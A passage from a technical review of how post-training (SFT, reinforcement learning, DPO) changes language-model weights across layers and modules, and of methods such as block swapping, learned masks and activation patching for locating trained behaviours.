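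With contrastive objectives, the control may itself create the early-layer change. With SimCSE, the slope in OPT-125m went from 0.332 to −0.233. According to Billa, these objectives give early layers of next-token models almost no gradient, and the control enlarges that tiny gradient into a full-sized step that is mostly noise.

### Does closeness to the loss explain the pattern?

Zhao and colleagues tentatively suggest that late layers change most because the training signal is strongest at the output and weakens as it propagates back. In plain gradient descent, a weaker gradient produces a smaller weight update. But Adam largely removes the gradient's scale, so a layer with small gradients can still receive nearly full-sized updates.

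Gradients are not always largest near the output. *Rethinking Adapter Placement* found sharp peaks in early layers. *GRASS* (2026) uses gradients to keep re-estimating which layers to train, on the premise that layer importance varies with the task and the stage of training. There would be little need to re-estimate if gradients always decayed in the same way from output to input.

Billa's learning rate schedule can't be the main cause of the activation slopes. The main set-up multiplies the learning rate by 0.95 for each layer down from the top, so late layers take larger steps. In the 24-layer GPT-2 medium, the bottom layer learns at about 31 percent of the top layer's rate. But the runs with a single learning rate have almost the same slopes. Lines fitted to their published readings give 0.52 for GPT-2 and 0.13 for Pythia-160m.

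A better candidate explanation for the weight changes themselves is that late layers' gradients keep the same direction for longer, which may carry those layers further from their starting weights. The equal-step control doesn't remove this difference, because it fixes the length of each step but not how far the layer ends up from its start. Over the 15,625 steps of Billa's runs on next-token prediction, steps in random directions would move a layer about 12.5 percent of its norm away from its start, while steps in similar directions would move it much further.

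Billa's results on BERT-base offer some indirect support for this. Barlow Twins produced gradients about 60 times as large as those of next-sentence prediction, a task where the model judges whether two sentences belong together. But next-sentence prediction had gradients that were far more consistent from one example to the next, and its average slope was 1.09, against 0.57 for Barlow Twins. These results compare objectives rather than layers, and they concern activations. A proper test would measure the consistency of gradients in each layer alongside the final ΔW.

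Activation profiles have a further cause that no control on weight updates can remove. Suppose a layer originally adds f(h) to the stream when it receives h. After training it computes f′ instead, and it receives h + Δh because earlier layers have changed too. The change in what it adds splits exactly into two parts:

f′(h + Δh) − f(h) = [f′(h + Δh) − f(h + Δh)] + [f(h + Δh) − f(h)]

The first bracket is the effect of the layer's new weights, and the second is the effect the altered input would have had under the old weights. Equal-step training limits only the first bracket. Altered inputs can build up along the residual stream, so late activations can change most even if every layer's weights moved by the same amount. Pythia-160m's hump suggests that this build-up isn't inevitable.

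When Billa froze the lower 12 layers of GPT-2 medium, the activations at relative depth 0.10 still changed by 0.091, slightly more than in the standard run. This change must have come from the embedding, the only trainable part before that point. At the output, the activations changed by 0.756, compared with 0.795 when every layer was trainable.

A rising activation profile is therefore weak evidence of where the weights changed or which changes matter. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* points out that an early change can influence more subsequent computation. In its intervention tests, one group of early layers was important for every task, while the important middle and late layers varied by task.

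### After reinforcement learning and DPO

Published weight profiles for reinforcement learning differ in shape. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared released 7-billion-parameter models trained with SFT or with reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. Reinforcement learning changed all transformer layers by about the same amount. It changed the embedding and the output matrix little, and the normalization weights hardly at all. SFT also changed mainly the transformer layers, but it altered the output matrix substantially too.

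Their profile shows the share of bfloat16 weights that changed by more than 0.00001. It doesn't measure how far those weights moved, so weights in late layers could have moved further even if the profile is flat. The share is even less informative for SFT, because 78 to 98 percent of the weights changed in the 7-billion-parameter SFT models, which left little room for late layers to show a higher share.

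Two models can have matching layer profiles but different weight updates. Wu and colleagues compared pairs of reinforcement-learning models layer by layer and found that the two weight deltas were nearly orthogonal, meaning that their directions had almost nothing in common. This is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' finding that separate runs tend to change the same weights, since the same weights can move in different directions.

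In models that process images as well as text, weight changes were distributed differently across layers. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) plotted the Frobenius norm of the change in each layer for three families of such models. Most of the change was in the middle third of the network, both after supervised training and again after reinforcement learning. But the paper's formula measures change from the base model. If the reinforcement-learning curve follows that formula literally, it also includes the change from the supervised stage, so the two curves would be somewhat similar regardless of what reinforcement learning changed.

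In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters with GRPO on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The relative change in weights was very uneven across layers, in a pattern that depended on the model and the task. Based on the weight and activation profiles of the four-billion-parameter Nemotron-Mini, they tried training only its first two and last two layers.

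These studies may not conflict. Wu and colleagues counted changed weights, Li and colleagues measured absolute norms in vision-language models, and Ghosh and colleagues measured relative change in LoRA runs. Applying all three measures to the same checkpoints would show how much of the disagreement comes from how change was measured.

The available figures for DPO are averages over layers, so they don't show how weight changes vary with depth. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) examined two models whose last stretch of pretraining used either ordinary web text or safety-related text. DPO changed the weights of both by a mean of about 0.17 percent per layer relative to the SFT checkpoint, based on a single seed. The paper also compared how far activations drifted in each layer, but found the differences too small and unstable to interpret.

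*The Geometry of Learning* (2026) comes closer to providing a depth profile for DPO. For models trained with SFT and then DPO, it subtracts the SFT checkpoint from the DPO checkpoint to isolate the weight changes from the DPO stage, but it averages the results over layers. The checkpoints, which include those of OLMo 2 and the Tulu 3 versions of Llama, are public, so other researchers could compute the depth profile without training anything.

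## How weight changes divide between attention, MLP and other modules

Full fine-tuning changes every type of matrix in a transformer layer, and the type that changes most varies between models. In the one case where published numbers allow the comparison, the MLP's share of the changed weights almost equals its share of all weights. Two kinds of module look like exceptions. Normalization weights seem to change much less than the matrices, though rounding may explain this, and the attention output matrix grew by about 40 percent in a family of distilled reasoning models.

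Most of the evidence consists of counts of changed weights, not measurements of how far they moved. Published counts range from about 5 to 98 percent of a model's weights, so we need to understand what the counts mean before using them to compare modules.

### Qwen3-14B, component by component

Bai and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B-Base with three models trained from it on mathematics. Two used SFT on a teacher model's solutions, written either with or without long reasoning ("think" and "no-think"), and the third used GRPO. The percentages of changed weights were nearly identical:

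| Component | SFT (no-think) | SFT (think) | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 97.04% | 97.04% | 97.03% |
| Transformer layers | 97.87% | 97.84% | 97.94% |
| Normalization weights | 55.23% | 55.23% | 55.23% |
| Output matrix | 97.89% | 97.88% | 97.94% |
| Whole model | 97.83% | 97.80% | 97.81% |

The table doesn't separate attention from the MLP, and a count this close to 100 percent could hardly show a difference between them anyway. The only visible difference is the low figure for normalization.

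That figure adds to the suspicion that the subtraction used the wrong starting checkpoint. The GRPO run made about 560 updates at a learning rate of 0.000001, so few weights should have moved much more than 0.0006. Normalization weights are often near 1, and a bfloat16 weight of that size has to move by at least 0.002 before its stored value changes. Smaller normalization weights could have changed, but 55 percent is surprisingly many for such a short run.

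Bai and colleagues also report a slightly larger maximum shift in the output matrix under reinforcement learning (1,556) than under SFT with thinking (1,541), a difference of 1 percent. They take this as support for the view that reinforcement learning works mainly by reshaping the output layer. However, their table lists both values as maxima for the whole model, and they attribute them to the output matrix only in the text.

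A simpler explanation is the output matrix's share of the parameters. If these magnitudes are sums of absolute differences, the largest array accounts for 5.3 percent of the total change in the GRPO model. The output matrix also holds 5.3 percent of Qwen3-14B's weights, so its weights would have moved no further on average than the rest. Wu and colleagues' models also show the opposite pattern, with SFT changing the output matrix more than reinforcement learning did.

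### Sparse updates in nearly every matrix

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found a very different pattern. It compared public checkpoints from before and after training with three reinforcement-learning methods (PPO, GRPO and PRIME) and four preference-learning methods (DPO, ORPO, KTO and SimPO). These methods left between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights unchanged, which the paper summarizes as an update to 5–30 percent of the model. SFT left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged.

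The updated weights were spread across layers and modules. For one DPO model and one PRIME model, Mukherjee and colleagues plotted the share of unchanged weights for every layer and every type of matrix, and found that it was similar almost everywhere. The exception was again the normalization weights, almost none of which changed.

Rounding alone could produce this exception. At the learning rate of 0.0000005 used in the paper's own DPO and PRIME runs, a normalization weight of 1 needs about 3,900 full-sized steps in the same direction before its bfloat16 value changes, while a weight of 0.02 needs about 120. Normalization weights may therefore have moved as far as the others without the change appearing in the saved file.

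One can work out numbers for individual matrices from the overlap that Zhu and colleagues measured between five reinforcement-learning runs in the 13th layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The overlap expected by chance depends only on how many weights changed. If each run changed a fraction p of a matrix, it equals p/(2 − p), and solving for p gives the last column:

| Matrix | Overlap between runs | Expected by chance | Implied share changed |
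|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.580 | 0.430 | 60% |
| Key | 0.580 | 0.413 | 58% |
| Value | 0.597 | 0.467 | 64% |
| Attention output | 0.552 | 0.373 | 54% |
| Gate | 0.575 | 0.437 | 61% |
| Up | 0.578 | 0.443 | 61% |
| Down | 0.585 | 0.453 | 62% |

The last column is approximate because the five runs did not all change the same number of weights. The changes are still spread evenly, with the MLP holding 88 percent of the weights in these seven matrices and about 89 percent of the changed ones. These figures come from one layer of one model.

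Within each attention matrix, the changes were much less even. Zhu and colleagues found that they formed horizontal stripes in the query, key and value matrices and vertical stripes in the attention output matrix. Each row of the query matrix produces one number in a head's query vector, and each column of the output matrix multiplies one number in a head's output, so both kinds of stripe correspond to particular heads or dimensions within a head. In one run, the changes peaked in the same places after 240, 720 and 1,200 updates.

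### The dispute over sparsity

Mukherjee and colleagues interpret the unchanged weights as a real feature of the optimization. They estimate from 21 saved checkpoints of a PRIME run that training never changed about 72 percent of the weights, that another 8 percent changed but returned to their original values, and that 20 percent formed a consistently updated "subnetwork".

To test this, they repeated DPO and PRIME training with the same data and settings but updated only the subnetwork. The restricted models scored slightly higher than the fully trained ones, by an average of 1.6 points for DPO and 2.4 for PRIME. The two versions also ended up with nearly the same weights, with 94 percent matching to within 0.00001 after DPO and 90.5 percent after PRIME.

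Most of that match was guaranteed, because weights outside the subnetwork keep their starting values in both models. If these runs left as many weights unchanged as the released DPO and PRIME models did (81 and 77 percent), about two thirds of the weights inside the subnetwork matched after DPO and about three fifths after PRIME. All weights matched at a tolerance of 0.0001. The experiment is good evidence that the benchmark scores didn't depend on the small changes elsewhere, but it isn't evidence that those changes never happened.

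Zhu and colleagues call the sparsity a surface artefact because bfloat16 rounding hides many small updates. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared, which would not happen if the unchanged weights had zero gradients. The GRPO run in *SparseRL-Sync*, where almost every 32-bit weight changed in a single update, also supports this explanation.

They think rounding is only part of the explanation. In their account, the pretrained model influences which weights get larger updates, and rounding then hides the smaller updates elsewhere. To test this, they shuffled attention heads and rotated the value and output matrices in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing the model's function. When they trained the altered model, its updates overlapped with those of the original run only at chance level in those two layers, while the overlap stayed high in the others.

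This shows that the pattern depends on how the pretrained model arranges its weights, but it doesn't explain why. Moving a head to another position also moves its stripes, which lowers the overlap unless the comparison maps the positions back. Rotation mixes large weights with small ones, so it changes which weights can cross the rounding threshold. Repeating the comparison on 32-bit master weights would separate the optimizer's effect on the pattern from the effect of rounding the stored weights.

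### Why reports range from 5 to 98 percent

The tolerance alone changes the count greatly for some models. Mukherjee and colleagues normally used a tolerance of 0.00001, but an appendix repeats the count with stricter limits:

| Model | Method | Changed, tolerance 0.00001 | Changed, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 18.6% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 31.5% | 31.9% |
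| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 19.2% | 47.6% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 4.0% | 28.2% |

At the stricter tolerance, which comes close to comparing the stored bits, 12 to 50 percent of the weights changed in the models in that appendix. The headline range of 5–30 percent therefore depends partly on the tolerance. The updates are still sparse in bfloat16, but much less so in the Mistral and Eurus models.

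Longer training also changes more weights, though the effect may level off. Zhu and colleagues found that two long runs from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model changed 62 and 64 percent of its weights, compared with 46 to 55 percent in three other runs. In the PRIME run, the share of weights left unchanged fell early and then settled near 80 percent.

Mukherjee and colleagues also cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in which 86 percent of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. This example is weaker than it looks because DeepSeek released the model and its base in an 8-bit format, which hides more small changes than bfloat16 does. Converting the files to bfloat16 doesn't restore the lost detail.

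The difference between SFT and reinforcement learning comes partly from the training data. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91 percent of the weights unchanged. DPO left only about 7 percent unchanged when the model had not first been trained on similar text. They conclude that updates are sparse when the training text is already probable under the model, because such text requires little change.

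Learning rates could explain some of the contrast. Bai and colleagues used a rate 50 times as high for SFT as for GRPO (0.00005 against 0.000001), and a higher rate pushes more weights over the rounding threshold. Mukherjee and colleagues' comparison of data sources relies partly on public checkpoints trained with different settings, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the data. A cleaner test would use the same learning rate and number of updates for both kinds of text.

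None of this explains the 98 percent that Bai and colleagues report for a GRPO model, so the most likely cause is still a different number format or starting checkpoint.

### DPO on toxicity, and the KL explanation

The idea that alignment barely changes the weights predates the sparsity dispute. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic. They built 24,576 pairs of toxic and nontoxic continuations, and training converged after about 6,000. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

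The weights hardly changed in any module. Across the embedding, attention heads and MLP blocks, the cosine similarity between old and new parameters was above 0.99, and the average difference in norm was below 0.00001. A cosine similarity of 0.99 still allows a noticeable change, since two vectors of equal length with that similarity differ by 14 percent of their length. The result gives the same limits for all modules, so it doesn't show which of them changed most.

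Lee and colleagues then looked at individual vectors in the MLP. The second matrix of each MLP block can be read as a list of vectors that the block adds to the residual stream, each scaled by an activation. Some of these vectors promote toxic words. Subtracting one from the original model's residual stream reduced the toxicity score to 0.305.

DPO left these toxic vectors almost unchanged but reduced their activations. Many small weight changes, spread over the layers, had shifted the residual stream away from the region that activates them. Lee and colleagues made the model produce toxic text again by reactivating the vectors. Small weight changes had therefore caused a large change in behaviour that was barely detectable in the matrices that store the toxic vectors.

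The changes can stay small even when training doesn't tie the model to a reference model. In reinforcement learning, this tie is usually a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the reference. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, 69.8 percent of the weights stayed unchanged with the penalty and 68.8 percent without it. SimPO, which has no reference model, also produced sparse updates.

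These results count against the explicit penalty as the main cause of sparsity, but they don't rule out every form of the KL explanation. Zhu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning limits each update even without a penalty, because it learns from the model's own answers and clips large changes in their probabilities. Suppose one update Δ changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most K. For small updates, this divergence is approximately

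½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the outputs are to each direction of weight change. If that sensitivity is at least μ in every direction the update uses, then

‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

The limit applies to a single update, so many updates can still add up to a large change. It is also weak where μ is close to zero, because weights that barely affect the outputs can change a lot without raising the divergence. This argument implies that modules with low sensitivity have the most room to change. Zhu and colleagues do not test which modules those are, because they consider sensitivity impractical to measure directly in models with long reasoning.

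### Singular values and the attention output matrix

Weight counts ignore the structure of a matrix, which a singular value decomposition makes visible. It writes a matrix as a sum of simple terms:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term in a weight matrix's singular value decomposition takes the input's component along one direction v, multiplies it by a singular value σ, and outputs the result along another direction u. Training can change the singular values, the directions or both.

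He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, divided each singular value after training by the corresponding one before. They compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and with reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained on long solutions from a larger model. The ratios were almost constant within each matrix and across layers. Averages for two of the four base models are:

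| Matrix | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.907 | 0.971 | 0.996 | 1.004 |
| Key | 0.908 | 0.972 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| Value | 0.903 | 0.951 | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| Attention output | 0.904 | **1.355** | 0.998 | **1.411** |
| Gate | 0.902 | 0.969 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| Up | 0.902 | 0.972 | 0.996 | 1.004 |
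| Down | 0.902 | 0.971 | 0.996 | 1.004 |

These ratios put a lower limit on the relative change of each matrix, because the norm of ΔW is at least as large as the distance between the old and new lists of singular values. If training multiplies every singular value by α, the relative change is at least |α − 1|. Instruction tuning therefore changed every type of matrix in the Qwen model by at least 9 to 10 percent. In the reasoning models, the attention output matrix changed by at least 36 to 41 percent. The lower limit for the other matrices is 5 percent or less, though they may have changed more through rotation.

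Weight decay could shrink all the matrices uniformly without any learning, since it multiplies them by the same factor slightly below 1 at each step. But shrinking them by 10 percent would take a lot of training, about 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 and a typical decay coefficient of 0.1.

It can't explain growth in the attention output matrix. He and Cao suggest that the larger values make the model more confident in a few tokens and less likely to end its answer, which would encourage longer reasoning. The factor was between 1.36 and 1.41 in all four reasoning models, despite their different sizes and families. DeepSeek developed all four, so the increase may come from its training procedure and not from learning to reason.

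The larger weights in the attention output matrix may also explain why it had the smallest share of changed weights in Zhu and colleagues' five runs, which started from the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in this table. When weights are 36 percent larger, an update must also be about 36 percent larger to change them in bfloat16.

He and Cao also found that training rotates the input and output directions of a matrix in nearly the same way. When they put the base model's input directions back into the attention matrices but kept the trained output directions, accuracy fell to zero on every benchmark. Applying the output directions' rotation to the input directions restored most of the performance. In the Qwen instruct model, accuracy on grade-school mathematics returned to 84.5 percent, compared with 85.1 percent originally.

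The collapse is weaker evidence than it appears, because the signs of singular directions are arbitrary. Reversing both u and v leaves a term unchanged, but combining directions from two separate decompositions can reverse one without the other. The restoration step also corrects these sign mismatches, so the test could give the same result even with hardly any rotation. A small change of any kind also tends to produce matching rotations among directions with similar singular values.

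The rule fits the MLP less well than attention. In the same Qwen model, reconstructing one side of the MLP matrices from the other gave 61.5 percent in one direction and 84.5 percent in the reverse. In the Llama reasoning model, the two MLP reconstructions reduced accuracy from 60 percent to about 39 percent, while both attention reconstructions preserved it. One of the MLP reconstructions made the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model collapse entirely.

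He and Cao report the same two patterns after reinforcement learning and conclude that different kinds of post-training affect the weights in equivalent ways. But Zhu and colleagues found that SFT distorted the singular values and substantially rotated the strongest directions, while reinforcement learning left both nearly intact. DPO and SimPO versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct resembled the reinforcement-learning models.

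Part of this disagreement comes from how change is measured. Zhu and colleagues divide the distance between the old and new singular values by the norm of the old ones. If every value shrinks by 10 percent, their measure gives a drift of 0.10, while He and Cao see an unchanged distribution. The disagreement about rotation is more direct, because uniform scaling doesn't cause rotation.

Zhu and colleagues also say that reinforcement learning avoids "principal weights", the largest entries in a version of the matrix rebuilt from its strongest directions. Rounding would also tend to produce this pattern, since many of these weights are large and need bigger updates to register. A training experiment gives more independent evidence. Starting from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they trained only the principal half of the weights in one run and only the other half in another. After 320 steps,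 average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 53.8 percent with the principal half, 55.4 percent with the other half and 57.4 percent with full training. After 500 steps, the scores were 55.4, 56.9 and 58.6 percent. The non-principal half scored higher than the principal half both times, but a gap of about 1.5 points between single runs is too small to show that the choice of weights matters much.

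## How to test which layers a trained behaviour depends on

The size of a weight change doesn't determine how much it contributes to the new behaviour, as the toxicity experiment on GPT-2 medium showed.

Suppose S is a measurable score, such as the log-probability that a model refuses a harmful request. For small weight changes, the change in S is approximately

ΔS ≈ Σ ⟨∂S/∂W_i, ΔW_i⟩

The sum runs over all matrices, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the gradient and the weight delta entry by entry and summing the results. A matrix's contribution therefore depends on how far it moved, how sensitive S is to it, and whether it moved in a direction that affects S. A matrix that moves by 1.0 in a direction where S rises by 0.2 per unit contributes 0.2. Another that moves by only 0.3, in a direction where S rises by 2 per unit, contributes 0.6, so ranking the two by the norm of ΔW would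 put them in the wrong order.

This approximation leaves out interactions between layers, so researchers also intervene on finished models. They can insert a trained block into the base model to see whether it is enough to produce the behaviour, or restore the base version of a block in the trained model to see whether the behaviour depends on the change. The two tests can give different results. For example, if the changes in two blocks can each cause a refusal alone, inserting either trained block makes the base model refuse, but the trained model still refuses when only one of them is restored to its base version.

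Deleting a whole layer removes what it learned in pretraining along with any changes from post-training, so this test can't isolate the effect of post-training. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* reports that removing one of a few "cornerstone" layers, found early in the network, often reduces a model to random guessing, but a layer can be indispensable even if post-training did nothing useful to it.

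### Correlation across many runs

Across their many fine-tuned models, Harada and colleagues correlated the size of the weight change at each relative depth with the overall gain in benchmark accuracy. The correlation was strongest at a relative depth of about 0.6, or around layer 19 of 32, well before the layers that changed most.

Two of their other measurements also point to the middle of the network. The weight changes in different base models were most alike there. SFT raised the intrinsic dimension of the activations (roughly, the number of independent ways in which they vary) from about 60% of the way through the network onwards, though the weights responsible could be in earlier layers.

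Changes to late layers can be important even when the correlation there is low. Suppose every run had to change the last layers by the same large amount to learn the answer format. The correlation there would be zero, but undoing the change would ruin every model.

The choice of dataset could also produce a correlation by affecting both how much the middle layers change and how much benchmark scores improve. Training on the FLAN datasets, which consist of older language tasks, lowered most scores, while Alpaca and UltraChat generally raised them. If FLAN also changed the middle layers less, a correlation would appear whether or not those layers caused the gains. A fairer analysis would compare runs with the same dataset, training method and total weight change, and test whether more change in the middle layers still predicted a larger gain.

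### Swapping blocks of weights

Zhao and colleagues replaced blocks of layers in base models with the corresponding blocks from the SFT versions, and did the reverse. Swapping early or late blocks lowered scores, while swapping middle blocks sometimes raised them slightly. In one experiment on OLMo2-13B, swapping the first 20 percent of layers lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by 0.001. Swapping the last 20 percent lowered it by 0.002, and swapping the middle layers raised it by 0.003.

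These effects are tiny, and even on MMLU's full set of about 14,000 test questions, an accuracy between 50 and 70 percent has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. Comparing two models on the same questions can be more precise, but it requires knowing how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern across other models and datasets, which supports it more strongly than the MMLU figures alone.

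They suggest that the middle layers are only loosely coupled to their neighbours and hold much of what the model learned in SFT. But the swap could also be harmless because the change in the middle block is irrelevant to MMLU, or because changes elsewhere make up for its absence. A swap can locate a trained behaviour only if the two complete models differ on that behaviour, so refusal or instruction following would be a better test than general knowledge.

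*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) uses a more suitable outcome. It concerns models trained to resist cues in the prompt that point to a wrong answer. The researchers selected questions on which the original model had followed such a cue, then gave that model the trained attention matrices from one block of layers. If h is the share of these questions on which a model still follows the cue, the block's effect is

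mediated fraction = (1 − h_spliced) / (1 − h_trained)

For example, if the trained model follows the cue on 20 percent of the questions and the spliced model on 40 percent, the block reproduces 0.6/0.8, or 75 percent, of the improvement. The fractions for separate blocks needn't add up to 1, because two blocks can each reproduce most of the same improvement. The researchers also compare the spliced and trained models question by question, because they may resist the cue on different questions.

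Another difficulty is that a transplanted block receives input from layers it was not trained with. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measured how much this matters by cutting models at about 60 percent of their depth and combining early and late layers in all four ways. Let Y(early, late) be the combined model's preference for the tuned model's next token over the base model's, in logits (the scores that the model turns into probabilities). Zhou measured it at the first point where the two original models would write different tokens. The effect of the tuned late layers is then

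after base early layers: Δ_B = Y(base, tuned) − Y(base, base)

after tuned early layers: Δ_T = Y(tuned, tuned) − Y(tuned, base)

The difference Δ_T − Δ_B shows how much the late changes depend on the early ones.

| Models | After base early layers | After tuned early layers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five instruction-tuned models, average | +0.759 | +2.439 | +1.680 |
| OpenMath2, on mathematics | +3.430 | +3.275 | −0.154 |

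A test that inserts only the late layers of an instruction-tuned model into its base would, on average, show less than a third of the effect those layers have in their own model. A weak result from a single swap is therefore poor evidence that a block's change is unimportant. OpenMath2, a mathematics model trained from Llama-3.1-8B, was an exception, as its late layers had about the same effect in the base as in their own model.

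The dependence was larger at later stages of post-training in the Tulu versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The difference was 0.458 after SFT, 1.732 after DPO and 2.202 in the final model. Zhou doesn't attribute the increases to particular training methods, because each checkpoint includes the effects of all earlier stages.

A controlled experiment showed that the trained answers alone don't determine which layers a behaviour depends on. Zhou trained pairs of LoRA models to give identical answers in four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. One model in each pair learned to respond to ordinary instructions and the other to invented codes such as "DAX". Using codes raised the difference by an average of 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, and it rose in all six pairs. A plausible reason is that the early layers have to learn what a code means before the late layers can produce the right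 format.

Zhou's main measurements cover single tokens at points of disagreement, in prompts without the usual chat format. At randomly chosen later disagreements, the difference was 56 percent as large. The method also only distinguishes early layers from late ones, so it can't identify an individual layer.

### Learning a mask over the weight changes

A method called ILA, short for "identify the important layers during alignment", scores every matrix at once. What it calls a layer is a single matrix. Llama 2-7B has 225 of them, seven in each of its 32 layers plus the output matrix. Ideally, the method would choose a mask value γ of 0 or 1 for each matrix,

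W_i = W_i,start + γ_i ΔW_i

and find the limited set of changes that gives the lowest loss on the alignment data. Testing all 2²²⁵ combinations is impossible, so ILA uses an approximation:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA until the loss is nearly stable.
2. Freeze the model and the adapters, and give every matrix the same starting score s.
3. Replace each 0-or-1 mask value with σ(s), which varies smoothly between 0 and 1.
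4. Train only the scores on the alignment data. This takes 128 batches, or about 11 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model.
5. Rank the matrices by score and keep, for example, the top 75 percent.

The gradient for each score is

∂L/∂s_i = σ′(s_i) ⟨∂L/∂W_i, ΔW_i⟩

This contains the same product as the approximation for ΔS, with the training loss L in place of S. ILA therefore accounts for sensitivity and direction as well as size. However, each gradient is computed with the changes in all other matrices present, so two changes that can substitute for each other may both receive low scores. The approximation also drops the limit on how many matrices count as important, so the scores rank the matrices but give no natural cutoff.

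ILA's developers compared rankings from three alignment datasets: LIMA (1,000 curated examples), No Robots (10,000 examples written by people) and Alpaca-GPT4 (52,000 examples generated by GPT-4). For the same model, the top 75 percent of matrices had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.90, meaning that 90 percent of the matrices in either set were in both. Two random sets of that size would score 0.60. The overlap among the lowest 25 percent, which follows from the same figures, is easier to interpret:

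| Difference between the two rankings | Similarity of top 75% | Shared part of lowest 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment dataset | about 0.90 | about 84% |
| Starting score | 0.78–0.88 | 63–81% |
| LoRA or full fine-tuning | 0.80–0.86 | 67–77% |
| Llama 2-7B or Mistral-7B | 0.66–0.75 | 39–57% |
| Random sets | 0.60 | 25% |

The rankings clearly contain information about the model, and much less of it carries over to another model. But changing only the starting score altered the ranking at least as much as changing the dataset. A starting score of 4 keeps 98 percent of every weight change, while a score of 1 keeps 73 percent, so the first gradients come from different models. Some of the agreement between datasets may therefore come from using the same settings.

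The developers then fine-tuned models again with the lowest-ranked matrices frozen, usually about a quarter of them. For Llama 2-7B trained on No Robots, they compared ILA's choice with simpler ways of freezing K matrices. HellaSwag tests common sense, and MT-Bench uses GPT-4o to grade conversations:

| Frozen matrices | MMLU | HellaSwag | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.58 | 59.46 | 3.98 |
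| Random, first draw | 44.23 | 59.71 | 3.96 |
| Random, second draw | 43.98 | 59.11 | 3.89 |
| First K | 44.02 | 59.32 | 3.71 |
| Last K | 44.61 | 59.21 | 3.99 |
| Lowest-ranked by ILA | 45.78 | 59.65 | 4.15 |

Training with ILA's chosen matrices frozen gave better results than training everything. Freezing the last K matrices barely worsened the results on these tests, even though late layers usually change most in SFT. The differences are small, and the developers averaged three evaluations, which doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

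Results for other models were mostly similar. Freezing the matrices that ranked low raised Llama-3.1-8B's MT-Bench score on LIMA from 4.79 to 4.93 with LoRA and from 5.12 to 5.23 with full fine-tuning. For Llama 2-13B, freezing raised MMLU and conversation scores but lowered HellaSwag by 1.0 point after training on LIMA and by 0.6 after training on No Robots. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on mathematical reasoning, freezing raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition from 13.3 to 16.7 percent, which is one more correct answer out of 30.

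Training only the top-ranked 30 percent of matrices preserved Mistral-7B's MT-Bench score, but training only the top 10 percent lowered it. The model scored 4.68 after LoRA training on all matrices, 4.75 with the top 30 percent and 4.39 with the top 10 percent. Using Llama 2-7B's ranking to choose the 30 percent gave 4.60, which was slightly worse but still usable.

These experiments show that the remaining matrices can learn the task when the low-ranked ones stay frozen. Because retraining lets the remaining matrices compensate, the original trained model may still have depended on its changes to the low-ranked ones. Removing those changes from that model, without further training, would test dependence more directly.

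### Patching activations

Activation patching runs the same text through two models without changing their weights. It replaces one layer's activations in the first model with those from the second, then runs the first model's remaining layers on the replaced activations.

In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) patched activations from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B into the base model and measured the preference margin, log p(preferred) − log p(rejected), on 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Patching raised the margin, with the strongest effect around layer 8 of 16. Chaudhury labels the tuned model "DPO" in the figures, but the result can't be attributed to DPO because the model is Meta's released Instruct model, which the methods section describes as supervised fine-tuned.

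A strong effect at layer 8 also can't show that layer 8's own weights are responsible, because activations carry earlier changes forward. The weak effect of late layers is puzzling, because a patch that replaces the whole residual stream at every token should almost reproduce the tuned model when applied after the last layer. Either the patches covered less than that, or the hybrids made by patching middle layers favoured the preferred answers more strongly than the tuned model does.

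The reverse patch, from the base model into the tuned one, changed little. Chaudhury takes this asymmetry as evidence that alignment information flows from the tuned model's middle layers. The result also suggests that the tuned behaviour doesn't depend on the tuned model's activations at any single layer, perhaps because later layers can restore the behaviour.

Chaudhury checked the patching result with LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero. The regression predicted the effect of patching from the distance between base and tuned activations at each layer. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, which seems to confirm the patching result, but the coefficient was −0.18, so larger activation changes at layer 8 went with smaller gains. LASSO also tends to keep only one of several correlated inputs, and activation changes in neighbouring layers are probably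 correlated.

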